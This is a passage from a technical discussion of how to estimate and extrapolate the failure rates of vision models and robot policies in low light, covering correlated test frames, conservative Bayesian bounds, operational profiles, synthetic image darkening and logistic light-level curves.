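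Conditions on a dark street barely change between two video frames. The same lamp is broken, the same person wears the same dark coat, and the camera keeps the same exposure. If the model misses that person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next, and if it detects them, it is almost as likely to detect them again. Night failures are likely to cluster more than daytime ones because every street has its own arrangement of lamps and shadows, whereas the sun lights most sites in much the same way.

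Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If a sample of n frames comes in groups of m frames each, it carries about as much information as the following number of independent frames:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here, ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a group are. It is 0 if outcomes from the same street are no more alike than outcomes from different streets, and 1 if all frames from a street have the same outcome.

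If ρ is 0.1, which is fairly modest, then 1,000 frames from a single street count as about 10 independent trials, while 1,000 frames spread evenly over 50 streets count as about 345. If ρ is 1, the single street counts as one trial, and one success leaves an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. The correction is only a rough guide for records without failures. A tester also can't estimate ρ from one street, because that requires comparing streets.

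A tester who wants 300 independent night trials should therefore use roughly 300 different people, at many different places and on different nights. Daylight trials need the same variety. If the 3,000 daylight trials were frames of one video, the 0.1% bound would be far too low.

Several researchers have tried to avoid assuming that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive upper bounds that account for the assessor's doubts about independence. Their paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a model with a separate probability that the software fails again right after a failure.

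In a later calculation of this kind, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) ask how confident an assessor can be that the failure rate of a self-driving car's safety monitor is below 1%. They calculate the worst-case confidence, which is the lowest across everything the assessor has not ruled out. If the assessor has any doubt that the trials are independent, this confidence first rises as clean trials accumulate, then falls and eventually approaches zero, because a very long clean run would also be expected if easy conditions had persisted. A long clean record from a single setting therefore can't make up for a lack of variety, although each additional success shouldn't be treated as bad news, since the result describes only the worst case.

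### Assumptions in place of night trials

Without night trials, a tester can narrow the range only by assuming something about the night.

The mildest assumption is that the model is no better at night than by day. This is usually plausible, although a model might raise fewer false alarms when it can make out less. For the car-park camera, the assumption raises the lower limit from 1.5% to 2%. The upper limit stays at 26.5%, so the assumption is of little use to a buyer who wants to know how bad things could get.

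A much stronger assumption is that the night rate is at most k times the day rate. Then:

overall failure rate ≤ r_day × (w_day + k × w_night)

For the model with 3,000 clean daylight trials and k = 10, the upper limit is about 0.33%. The simple calculation gave the same limit for 300 clean night trials, so the choice of k took the place of those 300 trials. With k = 100, the limit is 2.6%.

There is little basis for choosing k. In the simulated frames of Yee and colleagues, the error rate at night was about twice the daytime rate for YOLO11x and about 40 times for gemma-3n-E4B. For gemma-3-4b, the ratio has no meaningful upper limit, because its error rate was almost zero by day and 14% at night. Models with the best daylight scores tended to have the highest ratios because their daytime error rates were so small. A value of k taken from mediocre models would therefore be especially misleading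 for a model that looks excellent by day.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The third option is to use a prior belief. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor describes their belief about the failure rate before testing as a probability distribution, called the prior. Test results update the prior to a new distribution, the posterior, which gives the probability that the failure rate is below some limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this with the classical confidence statements used above, which measure how unlikely an unreliable system would have been to pass the test.

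A prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and experts can rarely say that much. With conservative Bayesian inference, they can say less. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presents the original version, in which the expert makes one statement: "I am 1 − x confident that the failure rate is no higher than y." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

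Before any tests, the worst prior puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y and the remaining x on a rate of 100%. The chance that the system fails in a randomly chosen case is then:

y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

If an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.05%, the worst-case chance of failure is 1.05%, almost all of it from the 1% of doubt. To justify a chance of 0.1%, the expert would have to be 99.91% confident that the rate is below 0.01%. Bishop and colleagues consider results based on belief alone too pessimistic to be useful.

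A small amount of testing changes this a great deal. A system that always fails can't pass a single trial, so after some successes, in the worst prior, the doubtful 1% moves to a lower failure rate where a clean record is still fairly likely. After 50 clean trials, the worst-case chance of failure is 0.0573%. It can never go below the original 0.05%, however many trials follow, unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. Doing so may be reasonable for a very simple program but is hardly credible for a vision model in the dark.

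The same formula applies to the night rate. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a model fails in no more than 1% of cases at night. Without night trials, the worst-case chance of a failure at night is 10.9%, which adds 2.7 percentage points to the overall rate if a quarter of use is at night. Fifty independent night trials without a failure would reduce that chance to 1.1% and the addition to about 0.3 points. Failure-free daylight trials would reduce neither figure if the developer's beliefs about the day and night rates are unrelated. They could help only if the prior also includes how closely the two rates are related, which nobody has measured.

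An assessor might try to avoid this by pooling the trials from all conditions and applying the method to them together. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) instead models a vehicle's failure rate separately for each driving condition, because the rate typically varies between them. Salako and Muhammad discuss other work in which he compared the two approaches and found that the pooled calculation, despite being "conservative", was sometimes more optimistic. They reply that the worst-case guarantee covers only the evidence and statistical model the assessor supplies, and that the results would have been conservative if the calculation had included the conditions.

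Their example concerns a different missing detail, whether a failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. After a single failure, an assessor who knew its type needed up to about ten trillion further failure-free trials to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knew only that something had failed. These numbers are far beyond any real test, but the error can go in the same direction here, and a log that records failures without the lighting can make a system look better than a complete log would.

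### How much testing can establish at all

A confident prior has to come from somewhere, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that testing alone is rarely enough to justify one. They consider a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing and an observer with no prior knowledge of its failure rate. If the rate is constant, the probability that the program runs without failure for a further time t is:

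t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. An observer would need to watch a system run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it will last another billion. Littlewood and Strigini chose such numbers because a requirement for airliners allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

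A strong prior belief in the system's reliability would shorten the test, but they find that the prior has to be nearly as strong as the conclusion. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has even odds of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand hours. The observer has to more or less believe that conclusion before the test starts.

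A good track record helps less than one might expect. If a company's last n products all met their target and we know nothing else, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software.

The argument is decisive for airliners but much less so for a car-park camera, where a few hundred independent night trials can check a modest target such as a 1% miss rate. A self-driving car that passes millions of pedestrians needs a far lower rate, so the limits of testing apply to it in full, by day as well as at night.

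Littlewood and Strigini also write that it was not possible to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software. This applies at any level of reliability. Vision models are a partial exception because illuminance is a measurable source of stress and affects image noise in a known way. There is therefore a better basis for extrapolating to darker conditions than for extrapolating to new environments with most software, although glare and coloured lamps cause problems that a lux reading doesn't capture.

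### When the mix of conditions changes

Even if a test includes night, its overall result can become outdated when the operating profile, the mix of conditions the model is used in, changes. Poor performance in a rare condition can also go unnoticed because it barely affects the average. If a model misses 30% of people on unlit ground but only 1% of visitors cross it, those misses add 0.3 percentage points to the overall miss rate, and the operator may see no reason to look further. At a site where 40% of visitors cross unlit ground, they add 12 points.

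The upper limit on the failure rate also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose a summer test has 3,000 trials with no failures, a tenth of them at night because a tenth of visitors came after dark. The overall limit is 0.1%. By December, half of the visitors come after dark, and the limit rises to 0.5%. Bishop and Povyakalo describe this as a loss of relevant trials. The test has only 300 night trials, so at most 600 of the 3,000 fit the December mix.

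The limit on the overall failure rate is most sensitive to errors in the expected share of rare conditions. In a numerical example, Bishop and Povyakalo divide 3,000 failure-free tests among five classes, one of which gets only six tests because it makes up 0.2% of expected use. If that class turns out to make up 10.2% of use, the overall limit rises from 0.1% to 4%. Adding 300 tests to that class in advance, 10% more tests in total, would have kept the limit at 0.22%. An operator who is unsure how many people will come after dark can likewise run more night tests than the expected profile requires.

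*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts a reliability bound by comparing how often each segment of a program's code runs under the old and new profiles. This is unlikely to work for vision models, because a typical neural network performs the same operations on a bright image as on a dark one. The tester has to define the conditions by external features, such as light level or type of site, and may overlook one that matters.

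Salako and Muhammad calculate their bounds for one "operational slice" at a time, such as dry urban driving by day, and warn that a bound holds only until the software or the environment changes. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly asks developers to make their claims explicit, because no system is dependable under all conditions. For a camera supplier, that would mean publishing the failure rate and the number of independent trials for each condition. A buyer can then weight each failure rate by that condition's share of use at their own site, and recalculate when the shares change, such as when the evenings get darker.

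## Testing on artificially darkened images

Most test sets lack night images, but testers can easily make substitutes by darkening labelled daylight images. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent darkened images without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate on darkened images is probably below 0.1%. That limit applies to real night images only if the model fails about equally often on both, which depends heavily on how the tester darkens the images.

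### Dimming a finished picture

The easiest method is to alter the picture after the camera has processed and saved it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as heavy compression.

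Some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C resemble effects seen in night photographs, including shot noise, motion blur and a change in brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the brightness change only as varying with daylight intensity. ImageNet-C also applies only one corruption at a time, whereas a night photograph usually has several at once.

Dimming a finished picture also gets the physics wrong:

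- Pixel values in a finished picture are not proportional to light. Cameras store roughly the 2.2th root of the light, so halving a pixel value corresponds to keeping a little over a fifth of the light.
- The picture stays too clean. Dividing a pixel's value by 1,000 shrinks the signal and the noise together and leaves the signal-to-noise ratio as it was, apart from rounding. In a real camera, a thousand times less light would make the ratio far worse.
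- A real camera compensates for the dark by amplifying its readings. Its night pictures are therefore often brighter and much grainier than a dimmed daytime picture.

Adding noise to the dimmed picture helps somewhat, but the added noise lacks the structure of real camera noise. In a camera, noise arises before the image is processed, and the processing smears it across neighbouring pixels and colours.

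### Darkening a reconstructed RAW image

Park and colleagues try to avoid these errors in DarkQA by adding the noise at the stage where a sensor would produce it. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Undo the camera's processing. They reverse the tone curve, colour correction and white balance, then keep only one colour per pixel, as a sensor would have recorded it. This gives an approximate RAW image.
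2. Add shot noise. They divide the signal by a factor between 100 and 300, draw a random photon count for each pixel around the reduced value, and multiply the result back up.
3. Add read noise, including the occasional large error that real sensors produce in extreme low light, and a slight colour cast.
4. Add row noise. Every pixel in a row gets the same random offset, which produces faint horizontal bands.
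5. Add quantization noise, a random error of up to half a step in either direction.
6. Process the image again. They restore the white balance and fill in the missing colours, reduce the exposure, and store the picture with the usual 256 brightness values.

Photographers measure exposure in stops, and each stop removed halves the light. If ΔEV is the number of stops removed, the signal shrinks to:

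new signal = 2^(−ΔEV) × old signal

DarkQA has five levels of darkness. The last column below shows the value a white pixel (originally 255) would have if only the exposure were reduced.

| Level | Stops removed (ΔEV) | Light remaining | White pixel becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1/4 | 136 |
| L2 | 4 | 1/16 | 72 |
| L3 | 6 | 1/64 | 39 |
| L4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 24 |
| L5 | 9 | 1/512 | 15 |

At L5, each image has only 16 possible brightness values, so rounding alone merges many objects with their background. Park and colleagues also made a version of every image with the exposure drop but no noise, which lets them measure how much damage the noise adds.

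Because the exposure drop comes after the noise, it shrinks noise and signal alike. Going from L1 to L5 therefore makes the picture darker but hardly lowers its signal-to-noise ratio, except through rounding, whereas seven fewer stops of light would make a real camera's readings far noisier. Park and colleagues call their noise level-dependent, but they give a single range for the light reduction in step 2. The levels are best understood as a scale of difficulty, since a lux reading from a real place can't be matched to a level.

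Darkening an image also does not add the motion blur, glare or lit lamps often found in night photographs. A darkened photograph taken at noon keeps its midday shadows and shows only the headlights that were on at the time.

### How models did on DarkQA

The pictures in DarkQA are 3,911 views from 52 digital models of homes. For each view, a program wrote questions by fixed rules, using the known position and class of every object. The questions cover the type of room, what the room is suitable for, whether an object is present, what colour it is and which object is nearest. For example, the program wrote a question about the nearest object only if at least two suitable objects were in view and one was clearly nearer. This produced about 9,400 question-image pairs. Models choose from a short list of answers, and random guessing would get 33.35% right.

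Park and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the questions without any image. Homes are fairly predictable, so a text-only model can beat random guessing, and its score indicates how much a model can get right without seeing anything.

Every VLM tested lost accuracy as the images got darker, and lost more when the images also had sensor noise. GPT-4o did best throughout. At L5, some VLMs scored below the text-only GPT-4, which guessed from the question without seeing the image. On colour questions, accuracy was already below that baseline at L4.

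For one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the researchers broke down the errors at L5:

- It missed 89.36% of the objects that were present, but reported only 4.96% of the absent ones as present.
- It answered "black" to 87.7% of colour questions, although only 15.0% of the objects were black.
- It gave "living room" as 67.0% of its room types, although only 32.4% of the rooms were living rooms.

A security camera that failed in this way would stop raising alarms after dark, and an operator who judged it by its false alarms might think it was working well. Other models can fail in the opposite way. In SynDORBench, gemma-3-4b seems to report a person in nearly every dark frame. A buyer could not tell from an accuracy score alone which of these failures to expect.

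Brightening the images with an enhancement program raised accuracy at L4 and L5 but lowered it at L1 to L3. Running such a program all evening might therefore reduce accuracy at dusk and increase it at midnight.

Park and colleagues also darkened the images in an existing test with open-ended questions and gave it to GPT-4o and people. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0% on the original images to 66.8% at L4, while the human score fell from 85.1% to 50.7%. GPT-4o may have done better in the dark because it receives exact pixel values, whereas people have to look at an almost black screen. It may also have been good at guessing answers from the questions.

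Darkened images keep their daylight labels, so a model is also scored on objects that people could no longer make out. For the owner of the car park, this is an advantage over real night images labelled from the dark picture alone.

### Similar images and similar error rates

Park and colleagues tested their method on pairs of real photographs showing the same indoor scene in normal and low light. They darkened each normal-light photograph and compared the result with the real low-light one. They also ran this test with the exposure lowered by the same amount but no noise added.

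Adding the noise brought the synthetic images closer to the real ones. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, the standard measure of pixel error, rose from 25.39 to 26.06 decibels, which corresponds to about 14% less squared error. An index of structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, rose from 0.757 to 0.785. The clearest improvement was in the noise itself. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the synthetic and real noise, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are the same, fell from 14.8 to 3.3.

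This is good evidence that the noise is more realistic than no noise at all. It doesn't establish that a model makes as many errors on the synthetic images as on the real ones, for a few reasons:

- A noise distribution records how often errors of each size occur, but not where they occur. Noise that forms bands and blotches can have the same distribution as noise scattered evenly, and a model may confuse a blotch with an object.
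- Averages over a whole image say little about a small part of it. A distant person covers few pixels, and those pixels may decide whether the model detects anyone.
- No formula converts a divergence of 3.3 into percentage points of accuracy.

The brightening program LLFormer is a warning here, since it made DarkDriving's night images more like the daytime ones but lowered the detector's score.

The direct check would be to run the same VLMs on the real dark photographs and their synthetic counterparts, but Park and colleagues compared only the images.

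In *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025), researchers trained copies of an object detector on images with different kinds of synthetic noise, then tested them on real frames that a Sony camera took at its highest sensitivity setting. The copy trained on the researchers' own synthetic noise did best, and they infer that this noise is the most realistic. The experiment is better evidence for using synthetic noise in training than in testing, because training noise only has to help the detector learn something useful, whereas test noise has to cause the same number of errors as real noise.

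### Ranking models and predicting a failure rate

A tester choosing between two models only needs a synthetic test to rank them correctly, but a tester deciding whether a model is safe to use at night needs a roughly correct failure rate, which is much harder to get. If every model failed exactly three times as often at night as on darkened images, the synthetic test would rank all the models perfectly and still understate every failure rate by a factor of three.

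Hendrycks and Dietterich calculate ImageNet-C's main score by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. ResNet-50 scores 82 for shot noise, meaning it made 82% as many errors as AlexNet. This relative score doesn't measure how often ResNet-50 would fail in a dark car park.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, illustrate the difference with blur rather than darkness. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and compared models' errors on them with those on the synthetic blurs of ImageNet-C. All the models in this table are versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training.

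| Training | Error, synthetic blur | Error, real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| Standard | 65% | 58.7% |
| Ten times more labelled data | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

The five models rank in the same order in both columns, so the synthetic blurs would have been a good guide for choosing among them. But the synthetic test overstated the standard model's error by about 6 points and understated the best model's by almost 7, so the best model's lead shrank from 20 points to 7 on the real blurs. Part of the discrepancy may come from the photographs' subjects, since the blurry pictures from Flickr show different scenes.

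AugMix and DeepAugment both train a model on artificially altered images. The alterations differ from those in the test, but they may still resemble synthetic blur more than real blur. Likewise, if a developer trains a model on synthetically darkened images, a test on similarly darkened images will probably overstate how well the model works in real low light. Buyers should ask whether the model was trained on such images before they trust the score.

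### The dispute of 2020

The blur experiment was part of a disagreement over whether synthetic tests are useful at all. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often did not carry over to real ones.

They did not compare raw accuracy, because a model that is better on ordinary images is usually better on difficult ones too. They measured what they call effective robustness:

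effective robustness = accuracy on the changed images − accuracy expected from the model's score on ordinary images

The correlation between models' robustness to image corruptions and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. ImageNetV2 is a newer set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure used to create ImageNet's test set.

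Hendrycks and colleagues countered that synthetic tests do work for some kinds of change. In their experiments, every training method that helped on the synthetically corrupted images of ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs. But when they trained ResNet-50 to classify North American shopfronts and tested it on French ones, its error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and none of the methods that alter training images helped much.

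Much of the conflict arises because the two groups compared different things. ImageNetV2 is not especially blurry or noisy, so there was little reason to expect resistance to blur and noise to improve performance on it. Taori and colleagues also wrote that their results didn't rule out that a particular synthetic change could predict a particular real one. Both groups tested image classifiers that are now old, but low-light testing still depends on the question they left open, which is whether performance in synthetic darkness predicts performance in real darkness.

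### Synthetic corruptions against real driving scenes

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of match for segmentation models, which assign a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes. The researchers scored each model on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity, and on ACDC, the Zurich group's real driving scenes in fog, night, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

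| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A correlation of 0.759 means that a linear fit to the synthetic scores accounts for about 58% of the variation in the real ones. The figure for night is about 7%. A buyer who picked a model for night driving by its brightness-corruption score would have done little better than by choosing at random.

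Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models and that researchers don't need to photograph difficult conditions. Given their own figures, that conclusion seems too strong for night. The high average correlation may largely reflect that some models are better than others at nearly everything.

Generalizing from 0.270 to all synthetic darkening would be just as wrong. The brightness corruption alters a finished picture and adds none of the noise, blur or headlights of a real night drive, so it was a poor candidate from the start. A method that works on RAW images might do much better, but this experiment didn't test one.

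The rest of the table suggests that neither a matching name nor a realistic look is a good guide to whether a synthetic corruption can substitute for a real condition. Synthetic snow looks unlike real snow, yet it had the highest correlation. Real fog correlated more strongly with synthetic frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice crystals laid over the image, than with synthetic fog. Testers have to compare scores to find out whether a corruption works as a substitute.

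### A person detector on real and synthetic dark images

Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, for a task close to the car park case. They ran one detector on images of real people in dark scenes and on images of people they had darkened synthetically.

They used AODRaw, a collection of RAW photographs from a Sony camera that includes rain, fog and low light. Since the images are real sensor readings, the researchers didn't have to reconstruct them from finished pictures. A RAW pixel value depends on the number of electrons that its cell collected:

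pixel value = gain × electrons + black level + read noise

They used the camera's gain, the amplification that photographers set as ISO, to convert each pixel value to electrons. They then reduced the number of electrons so that the remaining noise matched the sensor's, and converted the result back to pixel values.

#### How they matched the people

Light was not the only difference between the dark and the well-lit scenes. Size had a large effect, for example. On the real images, the detector's mean average precision was 0.11 for the smallest people and 0.36 for the next size group. Pais and colleagues therefore matched the people before they compared scores:

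1. They selected 500 people from scenes in normal light and a pool of 750 people from scenes in low light.
2. An algorithm paired each well-lit person with a dark one so that the differences in size were as small as possible overall.
3. They darkened each well-lit person's image until the average number of electrons in the box around that person equalled the number for the partner. They also set the gain to that of the partner's photograph.
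4. They ran the detector on the real dark people and on the synthetic ones.

They did this three times with different people. The ± figures are standard deviations across the three runs.

| Test images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Real dark people | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| Synthetic, with matched gain and noise | 0.31 ± 0.01 |
| Synthetic, with matched gain only | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
| Synthetic, with neither | 0.26 ± 0.01 |

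When gain and noise both matched those of the real images, the synthetic score was within the margin of error of the real score. Without the right noise, the test was slightly too easy, and when the gain was also wrong, it became too hard. The camera's settings therefore mattered at least as much as the noise, and a tester could easily overlook this.

This is about the result one would hope for, and it concerns the level of performance rather than just the order of models. However, it comes from one detector and one camera. The detector's developers had also fine-tuned it on RAW images from AODRaw, and a model trained only in daylight might respond differently to real and synthetic darkness. Pais and colleagues write that the model has difficulty distinguishing real from synthetic images, but they measured its average score, which can be the same for two sets of images even if the detector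 misses people for different reasons.

#### Labels in the dark

The agreement was weaker when Pais and colleagues counted a detection only if its box fitted the labelled box very closely. By that standard, the detector did better on the synthetic people than on the real ones.

This could mean that real darkness is harder for detectors than synthetic darkness or, as Pais and colleagues point out, that the real dark photographs are labeled less accurately. Someone who draws a box around a person in a dark photograph has to guess where the coat ends, whereas the synthetic images keep the boxes drawn on the well-lit originals. A detector could therefore outline a person in a real dark photograph perfectly and still score lower because the label was wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Photographs of the same scene in good and poor light would help, since annotators could then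 use the bright version to label the dark one.

#### Performance at different light levels

Pais and colleagues also measured how the detector's score depended on light. They started with the real people, whom they sorted into ten groups by the average number of electrons per pixel. The score did not decline in the dark. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.35 and was 0.32 in the darkest group, which spanned 3 to 34 electrons per pixel.

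They then darkened the images of the 500 best-lit suitable people to a series of levels, so the people and their sizes stayed the same throughout. In one version the gain stayed fixed, and in the other it rose to compensate for the lost light, as in a camera with automatic settings.

| Average electrons per pixel | Score, fixed gain | Score, adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,697 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
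| 25 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The detector stopped finding anyone at about 3 electrons with fixed gain, but lost only about a third of its score with adjusted gain. The light was the same in both versions, so most of the failure under fixed gain came from pixel values that were unusually low for the detector, and much less came from information lost to darkness. A test with fixed gain would badly underestimate how well this detector works in a camera that adjusts its own settings.

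The adjusted version also helps explain why the real scores stayed flat. The synthetic score fell by only two or three hundredths down to 25 electrons, a drop that differences between the real groups could easily hide. The steeper losses occurred below 25 electrons, where there were few real people, all in one wide group.

Synthetic images are most useful at light levels where real ones are missing, but they are also hardest to check there. Pais and colleagues had no real people to compare with synthetic ones below about 3 electrons. The two agreed at higher light levels, which gives some reason to trust the synthetic scores at lower ones but doesn't test them directly.

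The firm with the car park camera could run a similar comparison with its own equipment. It would need a few hundred labelled night frames from several sites, which it should collect anyway to estimate an upper limit on the night failure rate. If the model missed people equally often in the real and the darkened frames, the firm could use darkened frames to test more distances, clothes and camera settings than it could photograph at night. It would still need real frames to test headlights and wet ground, because darkening a daytime picture doesn't add them.

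### Simulators and image translation

A simulator can add such things because it renders the scene from a three-dimensional model, in which the tester can place every lamp. The model also records where each object is, so the labels are exact and need no manual annotation. But simulated images are less realistic than real ones, and Pais and colleagues note that most simulators and image generators don't fully account for camera sensor noise.

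In EgoNight, accuracy fell from day to night by about a third on rendered video pairs and about a quarter on recorded ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets showed different places, so the gap isn't purely simulation error. Still, someone who had only the rendered videos would have overestimated the loss on the recorded ones.

In day-to-night image translation, a neural network trained on many day and night pictures turns a real daytime photograph into a night scene, often with lit windows and street lamps. Because the network produces whatever looks plausible, it may erase a pedestrian in a dark corner or turn a bush into something like a person, while the label still describes the original photograph. The test would then count a correct answer as a failure, so people have to check the labels again, and much of the labor saved by reusing them is lost.

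## Extrapolating from a curve of performance against light level

A tester who controls the lamps can dim a scene and test the model on real camera images at each light level. If the tests stop at 35 lux and the model will have to work at 25, the tester can extend a curve fitted to the results, but has to assume that the curve keeps its shape below 35 lux.

### The S-shaped curve

A success rate can't exceed 100% or fall below 0%, so a straight line fits badly. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which is nearly flat in good light, falls through a middle range and flattens out again near zero. With E for the illuminance in lux:

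success rate = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / E)^k)

E₅₀, the midpoint, is the light level at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope, k, determines how quickly success falls as the light fades. Each halving of the light divides the odds of success (successes per failure) by 2^k. Halving the light from E₅₀ lowers the success rate from 50% to 33% if k = 1, and to 6% if k = 4.

The curve has its S shape when the light axis is logarithmic, so that every halving takes up the same width. Taking logarithms of the odds turns it into a straight line:

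ln(success rate / failure rate) = k × (ln E − ln E₅₀)

Results at two light levels are therefore enough to calculate k and E₅₀, as long as neither result is 0% or 100%. If the vision model fails often even in good light, the curve needs an extra parameter for the model's highest success rate.

### A robot arm in fading light

Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E-VLA*, measured such a curve for a vision-language-action model, which takes images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. They fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small open model of this type, to control a desktop robot arm with a single camera on its wrist. In the main task, the arm had to pick up an object and place it in a cup within a minute. The researchers used the same 10 object positions at every light level and gave partial credit when the arm picked up the object but failed to place it.

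The camera had a fixed gain and a fixed 10-millisecond exposure, so its pictures got darker as the room did. Even at 200 lux, the average pixel value was about 60 out of 255. One version of the model learned from demonstrations at 200, 100, 75 and 40 lux, and another only from those at 200 lux.

| Light level (lux) | Success, trained at four light levels | Success, trained at 200 lux only |
|---|---|---|
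| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 75 | 100% | 65% |
| 40 | 80% | 30% |
| 35 | 70% | not reported |
| 30 | 35% | 0% |
| 25 | 0% | not reported |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

The arm itself could still do the task in the dark. The same camera can also record events, which are changes in brightness at individual pixels. A version of the model that used both events and pictures succeeded 90% of the time at 20 lux.

### Extending the curve to darker levels

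Suppose the tests of the first version had stopped at 35 lux. The last two results give:

k = (ln(80/20) − ln(70/30)) / (ln 40 − ln 35) ≈ 0.539 / 0.134 ≈ 4.0

E₅₀ ≈ 28 lux

| Light level (lux) | Logistic curve | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 98% | 100% |
| 40 | 80% (fitted) | 80% |
| 35 | 70% (fitted) | 70% |
| 30 | 56% | 35% |
| 25 | 37% | 0% |
| 20 | 20% | 0% |

The curve fits the brighter result at 75 lux well, which might reassure a tester, but it greatly overestimates performance in the darker conditions.

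With only 10 positions, some of the gap could be chance. If the true rate at 30 lux were 56%, the result would typically vary by up to about 16 points in either direction, so 35% would not be very surprising. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result at 25 lux, because if the true rate there were 37%, the probability of failing completely at all 10 positions would be below 1%.

That calculation treats the curve as exact, but the curve's slope depends on a difference of 10 points, or one position. If the arm had failed at one more position at 35 lux, the curve would have predicted 33% at 30 lux and 11% at 25 lux, and chance could easily explain the rest. If it had succeeded at one more, the two fitted results would have been equal, and the curve would have predicted 80% at every light level down to complete darkness.

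*Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) shows how noisy such small tests are. Cowling accidentally ran the same model twice on a similar robot arm, 10 minutes apart and in similar light. The model succeeded at 7 of 10 positions both times, but the outcomes matched at only 6 positions, about as many as expected by chance. Cowling also calculates that a comparison with 10 attempts per light level would detect a real fall in success rate from 70% to 40% only about 12% of the time.

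So the main experiment alone can't establish that the logistic shape is wrong. But Zhai and colleagues also report results with 20 trials per light level, for SmolVLA and for a second robot model called π0.5. Drawing a curve through the 40 and 35 lux results in the same way gives:

| Test | 40 lux | 35 lux | 30 lux, curve | 30 lux, observed | 25 lux, curve | 25 lux, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
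| SmolVLA, 10 positions | 80% | 70% | 56% | 35% | 37% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, 20 trials | 77.5% | 72.5% | 66% | 35% | 57% | 2.5% |
| π0.5, 20 trials | 87.5% | 85% | 82% | 52.5% | 77% | 10% |

The curve overestimated performance in all three tests, and by more at 25 lux than at 30. The tests share a camera and a laboratory, so they aren't independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why all three errors were in the same direction. On a logistic curve, k would be the same everywhere. In the SmolVLA test with 20 trials, it is about 2 between 40 and 35 lux, 10 between 35 and 30, and 17 between 30 and 25.

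### Clipping and other thresholds

Clipping to black probably causes the steep drop. As the light fades, the signal from the object at first weakens gradually, and the success rate falls with it. Once the signal drops below the level that the camera stores as zero, the object disappears from the picture. Results from above that level don't show where it lies, so a smooth curve fitted to them can't be expected to predict the drop.

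Two more tasks, in which the arm had to sort objects by colour or stack one cube on another, support this explanation. At 75 lux, the model using pictures alone succeeded 100% of the time at sorting and 60% at stacking. At 25 lux, it scored zero on both, as it did on the main task. Because the tasks differ so much in difficulty, the model would probably not fail all three at the same light level unless the camera was responsible.

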